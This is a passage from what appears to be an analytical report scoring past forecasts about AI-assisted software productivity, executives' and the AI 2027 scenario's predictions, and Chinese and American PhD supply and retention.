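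Averaging the forecasts didn't correct the error, because nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction. Three quarters of the machine-learning experts expected AI to cut the time tasks took by at least 20 percent, and the least optimistic of them expected no change. One economist forecast that tasks would take 82 percent longer with AI. The economist may have expected a slowdown, or may have inverted the ratio between the two times, in which case the intended forecast was a 45 percent saving.

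### Felt speed and measured speed

After finishing their tasks, the developers estimated that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time, slightly less than the 24 percent they had forecast beforehand. Their estimate was 39 percentage points too high.

The developers in the trial could have stopped using AI if they had noticed it was slowing them down, but they thought it was helping. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for working faster.

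The developers' estimates of how long each task would take with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. They also had some sense of where AI would help, since the slowdown disappeared on the tasks where they expected the largest savings. But they misjudged the overall benefit, which is the figure that surveys usually collect and job forecasts use.

### Why the experts expected a gain

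Nearly all the earlier evidence pointed to a large gain. In GitHub's trial of its own assistant, Copilot, developers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot finished in 55.8 percent less time. That makes them more than twice as fast, so the usual phrase "55 percent faster" understates the result.

Becker and colleagues list that trial and five other studies, all with positive results. If we convert the gains in output into time saved, the results range from 21 to 56 percent and average about 33 percent. None of the six studies is known to have used a model as capable as GPT-4, so experts who knew this literature had reason to expect more from the tools of 2025. A forecast of 33 percent would still have missed by 52 points.

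The earlier studies differed from METR's in ways that inflated the expected gain. Some used small, artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server, which needs no knowledge of an existing project and probably resembles many examples in a model's training data. METR's developers worked on code that was about ten years old on average, with unwritten rules that they knew and the AI did not. One developer said the model didn't know it had to keep a particular line for the sake of older data.

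Other studies measured real work but used counts that AI can raise without more work getting done, such as lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project). The largest, summarised in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), covered 4,867 developers in three field experiments and found 26 percent more completed tasks, with larger gains for less experienced developers. Those developers could have completed more tasks by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47 percent more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI. That difference is not statistically significant, but counting lines could have made the same slowdown look like a large gain.

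Benchmark scores supported the same expectation. Newman (2025) notes in *Not So Fast* that AI systems often ranked with elite humans in coding competitions, where the problems are short and precisely stated and don't depend on existing code.

### Objections to the trial

Critics objected most to the developers' inexperience with Cursor, which only 44 percent had used before. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, the one participant with more than 50 hours of practice was much faster with AI. One person is weak evidence, and METR saw no improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as those who had not. These results would still fit a learning curve in which the benefit appears only after 50 hours, but the trial was too short to detect one.

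Hourly pay gave the developers no reason to hurry, with or without AI. METR chose it because a bonus for each finished task might have led developers to split tasks up or lower their standards. Some developers said that being in an experiment made them use AI more than was sensible. AI slowed down those who reported using it as they normally would by less, but it still did not speed them up.

Newman considered several other explanations and found that the data ruled out most of them. If developers had worked unusually hard on the tasks without AI to outperform it, the effect should have faded as the novelty wore off, but it did not. Developers left only 13 tasks unfinished, split about evenly between the two groups.

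The trial's narrow scope is a more serious limit. Becker and colleagues say that their results don't apply to most software development, and that beginners, new projects or unfamiliar code could see large gains. The 19 percent figure is therefore a poor basis for a forecast about all developers. But the narrow scope does little to excuse the experts, who were forecasting this trial and had the list of projects. METR had also told them that only 25 percent of the developers had used Cursor, a preliminary figure that turned out to be too low. They had reason to expect inexperienced Cursor users and still forecast a large gain.

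### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, many from smaller and newer projects. By then, developers were using agents, AI tools that carry out a whole task with little supervision. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
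| 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR calls the second figure "a speedup of -18%", which readers can easily mistake for a slowdown. The minus sign means less time, and the 2025 slowdown is +19 percent on the same scale. The blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) objects to overstated claims that METR had found an 18 percent productivity boost. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable.

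The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI would save 80 percent of the time on three of them and 5 percent on the other seven. The average saving is 27.5 percent, but if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial measures 5 percent.

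METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, although it believes the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded from interviews and surveys that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial could not show by how much.

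### Surveys and newer studies

METR (2026) next surveyed 349 technical workers. In the results, published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR expects speed to overstate the benefit, because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered with, such as making an attractive dashboard.

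The 2025 trial is a reason to discount even the lower estimates. Survey respondents recalled a 1.3-times gain in value for March 2025, when the developers in METR's trial were doing many of the tasks on which AI slowed them down. The survey covered different people and asked a different question, so the two results don't strictly conflict. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

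The respondents also forecast a gain of 2.5 times for March 2027. That forecast is still open, and unless METR finds another measure, it can only be scored against another round of self-reports.

METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and estimate how long each task would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which the researcher who ran the exercise considers a rough upper limit.

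Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculates that coding agents had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers got done, assuming that a line of code was as good and as concise as before. Some colleagues at METR disagree, and that assumption is the weak point because AI readily produces extra lines.

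Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked code through to finished software at 718 companies. They compared companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all, rather than running a randomised trial. Agents raised lines of code by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. Completed work items did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. Reviewers took longer over each change and sent more of them back. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports a similar pattern among 22,000 developers tracked by the analytics company Faros AI, with review times and bugs growing several times faster than individual output.

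The newest controlled study gave AI to every participant, which avoids the problem of developers who refuse to work without it. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), each participant had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because no group worked by hand, the pilot can't show how much time either model saves compared with no AI.

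### Wrong or early

The experts predicted that the coding tools would speed developers up, but the trial found that the tools slowed them down. The experts made this error even though they knew the tools, the projects and roughly who the developers were.

The experts seem to have been right about where coding tools were heading, but early. Within a year, the best estimate for the returning developers had changed from a slowdown to a speedup, in data that probably understate the gain, and models have improved a lot since. The size of the saving is less clear. A 38 percent cut in time is at the edge of the interval for returning developers and well outside the one for new recruits. A cut that large is plausible for coding in late 2026, but no randomised trial on mature projects has found one, and Chen and Stratton's results suggest that much of any saving is lost in review before the software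 is finished.

Forecasts like these may soon be impossible to score. They compare working with AI to working without it, and fewer developers each year will agree to work without it. METR is considering higher pay and shorter, more intensive trials to bring them back. If that fails, researchers can still measure how much better one model is than the last, but they would have no outcome to compare with a forecast of AI's total effect on a developer's speed.

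## Forecasts by AI executives and the AI 2027 scenario

Some of the people who build AI systems have predicted how those systems will affect programming and by when. The dates were often only months away, and several have passed. These forecasters see new models before the public does, which should help them. They mostly got the direction right but expected change too soon, and their forecasts of what AI could do have held up better than their forecasts about jobs.

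### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known of these forecasts in a public interview on 10 March 2025 (Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He thought that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest, and that it might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months, or by March 2026.

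Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests Anthropic's own experience, but then spoke of "the world". Three days later Fortune (2025) reported it as a forecast about "all the code produced" and wrote that thousands of jobs could be lost as a result. But in the answer containing the forecast, Amodei had also said that programmers would still need to decide what a program should do, design it and judge whether it was secure. As long as AI couldn't do those things, he expected it to make programmers more productive. He thought AI would eventually do those things too, but gave no date.

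| When | Whose code | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | All software | about 40%, or 20–25% of code in production |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | "pretty much 100%" |
| January 2026 | Most other businesses | about 20–40% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, code merged into its products | more than 80% |

The autumn 2025 figures are weak evidence because The Information, a technology news site, got them by asking Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which cited industry surveys and gave the forecast an F. One start-up founder told the site that 90 percent might be right for the parts of a website that users see. The January estimate for other businesses comes from Fortune (2026), which called the forecast largely true of Anthropic but wrong for code overall. The 90 percent forecast could be right only if both estimates were far too low.

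The forecast **missed** for software as a whole. What happens inside AI companies barely affects that result, because the combined staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is equal to less than 0.1 percent of the number of professional developers worldwide, based on figures from Crane and Soto and from JetBrains.

If Amodei meant only Anthropic, his forecast was much closer, though it probably still came true later than he predicted. In October 2025, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, concluded that Amodei had more or less claimed that AI was writing 90 percent of Anthropic's code, but that this wasn't true. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote on X that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months and "pretty much 100%" of the company's (Fortune 2026).

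According to VibeCodeHQ, Anthropic later reported a lower figure, saying that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code its engineers merged in May 2026. Cherny may have been counting something else, but a company's count of merged code is better evidence than a post on X. If the true figure had been above 90 percent, Anthropic would probably have said so. The forecast therefore **missed** for Anthropic too, and so did the forecast of "essentially all" by March 2026, although Amodei hedged that one with "may".

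Even so, Amodei foresaw a change that simple extrapolation would have missed. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025, so a forecast of no change would have been off by more than 75 percentage points by May 2026.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much work it does. Suppose a developer used to write 100 lines a day. If AI now writes 90 of them, its share is 90 percent. Its share is also 90 percent if the developer still writes 100 lines and AI adds 900 lines of small tools that nobody would have bothered to write before. Kwa suggests such extra code may be worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as normal code. At 10 percent, the developer in the second case produces ten times as many lines as before but only 1.9 times as much value.

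In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a forecast about the next decade but too large for one about the next six months.

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei made another short-term forecast, saying that the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI handling most or all of software engineering, according to Fortune's article on Cherny. The forecast is **still open** until January 2027, but he named no measure for judging it.

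### Other deadlines that have passed

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that tracks public predictions, had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September 2026. It marked only one as a hit, a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses include Amodei's 90 percent forecast and two other executives' forecasts for 2025.

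Elon Musk forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This **missed** on any ordinary reading, since AI systems then still could not do many tasks that people find easy. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The Ledger counts this as a miss too, but **not scorable** is a better description, because companies were paying for coding agents by then and nobody has defined how much work an agent must do to have joined the workforce.

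The Ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", so its hit rate of one in five is weak evidence about executives' forecasts in general. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, looked at how far off the forecasts were and reached a more favorable conclusion. He found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months.

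That rule moves the final deadline in Amodei's forecast to September 2026. Anthropic's own code roughly fits the later date. Most other businesses started the year at 20 to 40 percent and were probably still far short of the forecast.

### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The warning is **still open** until May 2030. It will be hard to grade even then, because Amodei didn't specify a measure and official statistics don't have a category for entry-level white-collar jobs. The number of office workers in their early twenties in the household survey would be a workable substitute.

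An occupation that loses half its jobs in five years shrinks by about 13 percent a year, and few have ever shrunk that fast. American computer programming came close, losing 45 percent of its jobs between May 2019 and May 2024. For Amodei to be right, entry-level jobs would have to fall by a similar amount across all office work, including law, finance and administration.

So far the data show a worse job market for beginners, but not a decline on that scale. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. It thinks AI may be part of the reason. The payroll study found a 16 percent relative fall in young workers' employment, or about 6 percent a year. At that pace their employment would take about 11 years to halve, and only in the occupations most exposed to AI.

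The blogger Haldar points out that job advertisements have looked stronger than young people's employment. But an advertisement may be for a job that requires ten years' experience, which a recent graduate doesn't have.

The data rule out only the early end of Amodei's range, since half of these jobs had clearly not disappeared by May 2026. His warning covered the whole five years, and AI has improved a great deal since the payroll study.

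### The AI 2027 scenario

On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years of AI. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at a fictional company called OpenBrain in early 2027, and then the rest of AI research. By the end of that year, it far surpasses people at every intellectual task.

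Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including the forecaster Eli Lifland, wrote the scenario one period at a time. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 they assumed that AI would speed up its own development, and they warned that this part was much less certain.

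Four of the scenario's claims concern technical work up to the end of 2026:

| Date in the scenario | Claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Coding agents sometimes save hours or days, but are unreliable | Met |
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster | Partly met |
| Late 2026 | AI has taken some jobs and created others | Not scorable |
| Late 2026 | The job market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil" | Not scorable |

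The claim about agents was right. Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR's trial, in which early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced developers, fits the claim's point about unreliability.

In the AI 2027 scenario, "50% faster" research means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and more computing power accounts for the rest. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, overall progress is therefore 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.25 times as fast.

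Outsiders can rarely check such a claim, but METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that a benchmark index of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI.

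Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and conclude that reality is now five months ahead of the scenario. One of their calculations uses a speed-up of 1.2 times for May 2026, close to the scenario's 1.25 for a few months earlier. The speed-up therefore seems to have arrived slightly late and then grown faster than the scenario predicted.

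The evidence is thin, though. METR would not be surprised by an overall figure as low as 1.3, and its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

The two claims about jobs are much vaguer. "Turmoil" has no agreed measure, and new technology removes some jobs almost every year. Employment of young developers had been falling since late 2022, more than two years before the scenario came out, so a forecaster who expected the trend to continue would have described the market of late 2026 about as well.

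### How the forecasters graded themselves

A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and its writers didn't all think it was the most likely course of events. They chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely year for superhuman AI, but their median dates, by which they saw a 50 percent chance, were later. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 and 2029 15 percent each, and later years the remaining 50 percent, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-writer Scott Alexander advised readers to think of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was roughly a one in five chance of things moving at least that quickly.

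In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario, rather than marking the scenario right or wrong. A pace of 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast.

AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so on a simple calculation it moved at a third of the predicted pace. The forecasters also expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real projects, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 percent, a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, above the predicted $18 billion.

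Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. They averaged the results by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a higher figure of 75 percent.

The grade also depends on the version of the forecast. METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a person. Progress on that measure was 104 percent as fast as a central forecast from the AI 2027 project's April 2025 model, but only 66 percent as fast as the project's published graph, which contained an error.

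In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, so part of the increase may come from removing the one for SWE-bench Verified, which was among their worst misses. They judged the section on coding in early 2026 "very on-point" and the section on mid-2026, in which China nationalises its AI research, more of a miss.

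Todd, who had no part in AI 2027, considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. AI 2027 underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

### Criticism and replies

The most detailed criticism of AI 2027 concerned the model behind its dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland acknowledged that Peter Johnson and the pseudonymous blogger titotal had found faults in the model, and his team then corrected some of them. He rejected titotal's view that such exercises have little value, arguing that a concrete story gives critics something specific to dispute. He was disappointed that so few critics had written good alternatives.

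Lifland and colleagues have since described a serious weakness of their own in using METR's measure to forecast when AI will automate coding. The result depends heavily on whether each doubling of the task length takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then:

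4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

If each doubling takes only 5 percent less time, the total is 80 months. A small change in this assumption, which the data can barely test, therefore moves the date by more than three years. The team now also uses two other methods, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up engineers. All three gave similar dates in August, which is somewhat reassuring, although the same people chose the inputs for each.

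Their forecasts have also changed. After publication, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts moved from 2028 to 2030. In April 2026 he moved his date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November, after METR's assessment, the whole team forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

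Forecasters should respond to new evidence, and this team publishes its changes in both directions. But even under its most aggressive August forecast, a speed-up as large as the one the team inferred in November had less than a 4 percent chance. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and outsiders can't tell which because of the redactions. If the 1.4 figure for all developers is closer to the truth, the speed-up from AI is only about 1.3 times by the same arithmetic.

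### Capability forecasts and job forecasts

| Forecaster | On what AI can do | On jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Too early about AI-written code, by months at Anthropic and by much more elsewhere | Half of entry-level office jobs gone by 2030 at the latest: still open |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | Reality moved at 70–90% of the predicted pace | "Turmoil" for junior engineers: not scorable |
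| Todd | Too slow, with 32% forecast for the end of 2026 on a hard mathematics benchmark and 94% reached by September | No large effect on employment by now: met |

Todd underestimated the technology but was right that it would have little effect on jobs by 2026. Most other forecasters expected the same, and Todd finds that they were also right, even though AI advanced faster than they expected. Even someone who knew how good the models would be in 2026 could have been wrong about the job market.

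Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same split in Kokotajlo's earlier work. The technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026, such as chatbots that reason in notes to themselves, mostly came true, but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo argues that forecasters could predict the technology by extending trend lines, even when the results sounded like science fiction, but that this method often fails for politics and the economy.

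The AI Futures Project's latest forecast will test the link between capability and jobs more directly. The project's members give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so it could not be scored if there were a pause. It also predicts what AI could do, not whom employers would dismiss.

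## Forecasts about researchers and where they work

A doctorate takes several years, so most of the people who will earn one in the next few years are already enrolled. Forecasters can use university enrollment counts to predict how many new researchers a country will produce. It is harder to predict where those researchers will work, because that depends on visas, pay and politics, and harder still to predict how AI will affect their jobs.

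### China's doctorates in 2025

In August 2021, Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology projected in *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* that by 2025 Chinese universities would produce more than 77,000 STEM PhD graduates a year, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. Their main count includes medicine as well as science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

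China's Ministry of Education publishes the number of students who start a doctorate each year. For every 100 who started one in a STEM field, about 93 people graduated six years later. Zwetsloot and colleagues applied that ratio to the 83,134 students who started in 2019 and projected 77,179 graduates in 2025. Those students had enrolled two years before the projection came out.

The US government publishes no equivalent count of new doctoral students. For the American figure, the team took the growth in first-time STEM doctoral enrolment from a survey of graduate schools, 2.85 percent a year, and assumed that the number of graduates would grow at the same rate from 2019:

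33,759 × 1.0285⁶ = 39,959

China had 112,900 doctoral graduates in 2025, up from 97,200 in 2024, according to its official education bulletins (*2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报*, 2026; *2024 年全国教育事业发展统计公报*, 2025). Both figures cover all fields, so scoring the projection requires an assumption about the STEM share.

| Assumed STEM share | STEM doctorates in 2025 | Projection of 77,179 |
|---|---|---|
| 79% (share in 2019) | 89,000 | 13% too low |
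| 76% (share in 2015) | 86,000 | 10% too low |
| 71% (share in 2010) | 80,000 | 4% too low |
| 68% | 77,000 | correct |

China awarded more than 77,000 STEM doctorates unless the share fell below all of those earlier levels. The Chinese half of the forecast is therefore **met**, and the actual number was probably about a tenth higher.

The method also beat the naive benchmark. Chinese STEM doctorates grew by 4 percent a year from 2010 to 2019, and extending that trend would have given about 63,000 in 2025. The acceleration appeared in the enrolment data before the graduation figures.

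The team's projections for 2022 can be compared with that year's counts by field under two narrower definitions. The first leaves out health sciences, as the technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) does. The second also leaves out Chinese medical degrees but adds social sciences, which is close to the definition in the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026).

| Doctorates in 2022 | China, projected | China, counted | US, projected | US, counted |
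|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM without health sciences | 43,140 | 50,970 | 33,020 | 33,820 |
| Science and engineering, with social sciences | 45,153 | 53,400 | 46,367 | 44,700 |

The Chinese projection was 15 percent too low under both definitions. The American projection was within 4 percent, although the organisations count American degrees slightly differently.

The six-year lag may explain the Chinese error. Zwetsloot and colleagues noted that most Chinese doctoral students finish in three to five years, and warned that their estimates might be conservative for that reason. Suppose that 85 of every 100 students finish, and that they take four years. If the number of new students grows by 4.5 percent a year, as it roughly did in the years behind the ratio, there will be 93 graduates for every 100 people who started six years earlier:

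85 × 1.045² ≈ 93

But new enrolment grew by about 12 percent a year from 2016 to 2019. At that rate the same students, finishing just as quickly, would produce a higher ratio:

85 × 1.12² ≈ 107

A forecaster who kept using 93 would be 13 percent too low, which is close to the actual error in 2022.

The American half of the forecast is **still open**, because the latest count covers the academic year that ended in June 2024, but it will probably turn out slightly too high. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, part of the US National Science Foundation, counted 42,897 science and engineering doctorates in 2019 (*Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate*) and 45,929 in 2024 (*Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*). That is 7 percent growth in five years, compared with the 12 percent that Zwetsloot and colleagues projected for a similar group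 of fields. If STEM doctorates grew at the slower rate, there were about 37,000 in 2025.

The team also made a broader claim, that China would graduate nearly twice as many STEM PhDs as the United States. This was too low with either American figure, since the ratio was probably between 2.1 and 2.4. China has about four times as many people, so it still awards fewer STEM doctorates per person.

Which country leads can depend on the definition used. When Zwetsloot and colleagues included social sciences, which are more popular in the United States, they found America still ahead in 2019 and projected that China would overtake it in 2023. According to the National Science Board, which uses American figures reported to the OECD, China overtook the United States in 2019, before the team made its projection.

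Many people with doctorates also do not become researchers. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a 2019 Peking University study in which about two thirds of Chinese PhD graduates in the private sector had jobs without research and development. Fewer than half of American PhD holders worked in research and development. Some of China's medical doctorates train doctors to treat patients. The forecast did well partly because it predicted only the number of graduates and did not try to predict employer demand, which the shortage forecasts by IDC and others got wrong.

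The number of graduates will keep rising for some years. China admitted 201,600 new doctoral students in 2025, 18 percent more than in 2024.

### Whether foreign graduates stay in America

About 42 percent of American STEM doctorates went to international students in the 2010s, so the American supply of researchers depends on how many of them stay. Zwetsloot and colleagues wrote that at least 75 percent of international STEM PhD graduates had historically stayed for ten years or more. They did not predict a future rate, and said it remained to be seen whether the country could keep attracting and retaining as many. The statement is **not scorable** as a forecast, but a reader could reasonably have assumed the 75 percent rate would continue.

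That prediction would have been a little too high. The National Science Board reports that 68 percent of the foreign students on temporary visas who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2012 and 2014 lived in the United States in February 2023. Excluding social scientists, whose rate was 49 percent, the figure was roughly 70 percent. In computer and mathematical sciences, the closest category to AI, it was 76 percent.

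The Board's data also allow a test of the forecasts graduates make about themselves. A government survey asks them as they finish whether they intend to stay. The table compares those plans with where people who graduated in nearly the same years were living a decade later.

| Citizenship | Planned to stay (2012–15 graduates) | In the US in 2023 (2012–14 graduates) |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 73% | 68% |
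| China | 83% | 85% |
| Iran | 89% | 96% |
| India | 86% | 75% |
| Taiwan | 73% | 66% |
| Turkey | 63% | 50% |
| South Korea | 64% | 45% |

The total was only 5 points too high, a good result for a ten-year forecast, but the errors for some groups were larger, in both directions. South Korean graduates, for example, overestimated by 19 points. Firm job offers were a worse guide than plans. Only 45 percent of the 2012–15 graduates already had a definite post in the United States, far fewer than eventually stayed.

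American policymakers worry most about losing Chinese graduates, most of whom planned to stay and did. The share planning to stay has since fallen slightly, to 79 percent among those who graduated between 2020 and 2023. Among Indian graduates, the share rose to 88 percent.

### Warnings about AI talent

The most prominent claims about AI researchers moving between countries can't be scored. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI and defence, warned in its 2021 final report that China could overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. The warning has a deadline, but it is **not scorable** because leadership in AI has no agreed measure and the commission wrote the report to change those trends.

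The most often quoted figures on where AI researchers work come from MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. Its *Global AI Talent Tracker* recorded where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had studied and where they worked. Between 2019 and 2022, the United States kept the largest share of top researchers, but its share fell while China's grew. These figures are measurements, not predictions, so they can't be scored. Anyone who extends the two data points into the future is making their own forecast, and a change in who submits papers to the conference would alter the shares even if no researcher changed countries.

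The stay rates are measured on the same people over time, so they are better evidence about departures. But they cover all foreign doctoral graduates, and a country could keep three quarters of those while losing many of its best AI researchers. They also exclude people who came to the United States after earning a doctorate elsewhere.

### The 2025 changes in visas and funding

In 2025 the US government tightened its visa rules and cut research funding, and many people predicted that scientists would leave. ITIF cites a poll by the journal Nature in which 75 percent of American researchers said they were considering a move abroad. As a forecast of departures, the poll is **not scorable**, because it gives no date and considering a move is a much weaker commitment than planning one. People who feel strongly about leaving are also more likely to answer such a poll.

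Some of the effect on students is already visible. International enrolment in science and engineering at American institutions fell by 9 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. The main cause was a 24 percent drop in master's students from India. That is a large change for one year, but most master's students don't become researchers, so it is weak evidence about the supply of scientists.

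Doctoral students matter more, but the latest detailed counts of them predate the changes. NCSES's *Enrollment of master’s students and doctoral students in science, engineering, and health* (2026) lists 312,148 doctoral students in those fields in 2024, up 1.7 percent in a year. Universities awarded 16,738 science and engineering doctorates to temporary visa holders that year, only 27 fewer than in 2023. Visa holders earned 61 percent of the doctorates in computing and 54 percent of those in engineering, so any lasting fall in foreign enrolment would hit those fields hardest.

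Federal funding has a less direct effect. FASEB reports that federal agencies supported about 14 percent of graduate students in science, engineering and health in 2024. Cuts could directly end support for at most one student in seven, but universities might also admit fewer students if they expected less research money.

A forecast about these changes would take years to score. If American doctorates also take about six years, a fall in new doctoral students in 2025 would reduce the number of graduates around 2031. Departures should show up sooner, but NCSES calculates stay rates only for odd-numbered years, and the 2023 figures are based on where people lived on 1 February. If the 2025 survey used the same date, it came too early to record most of the changes, and the 2027 survey will be the first useful one.

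### What AI researchers expected AI to do

Researchers have also forecast the progress of AI itself, and some of the dates they gave have passed. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or writing a song good enough for the top forty. For each task, respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that the task was feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try.

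Levermore scored the answers in February 2023. Because of the one-year allowance, the scoring covered predictions for the first five and a half years. Levermore grouped the tasks by the chance that the median researcher had given them and added up the expected number of successes:

4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% ≈ 9

Levermore judged that AI had reached ten of the milestones, with a 90 percent confidence range of seven to 15. Taken together, the forecasts are **met**.

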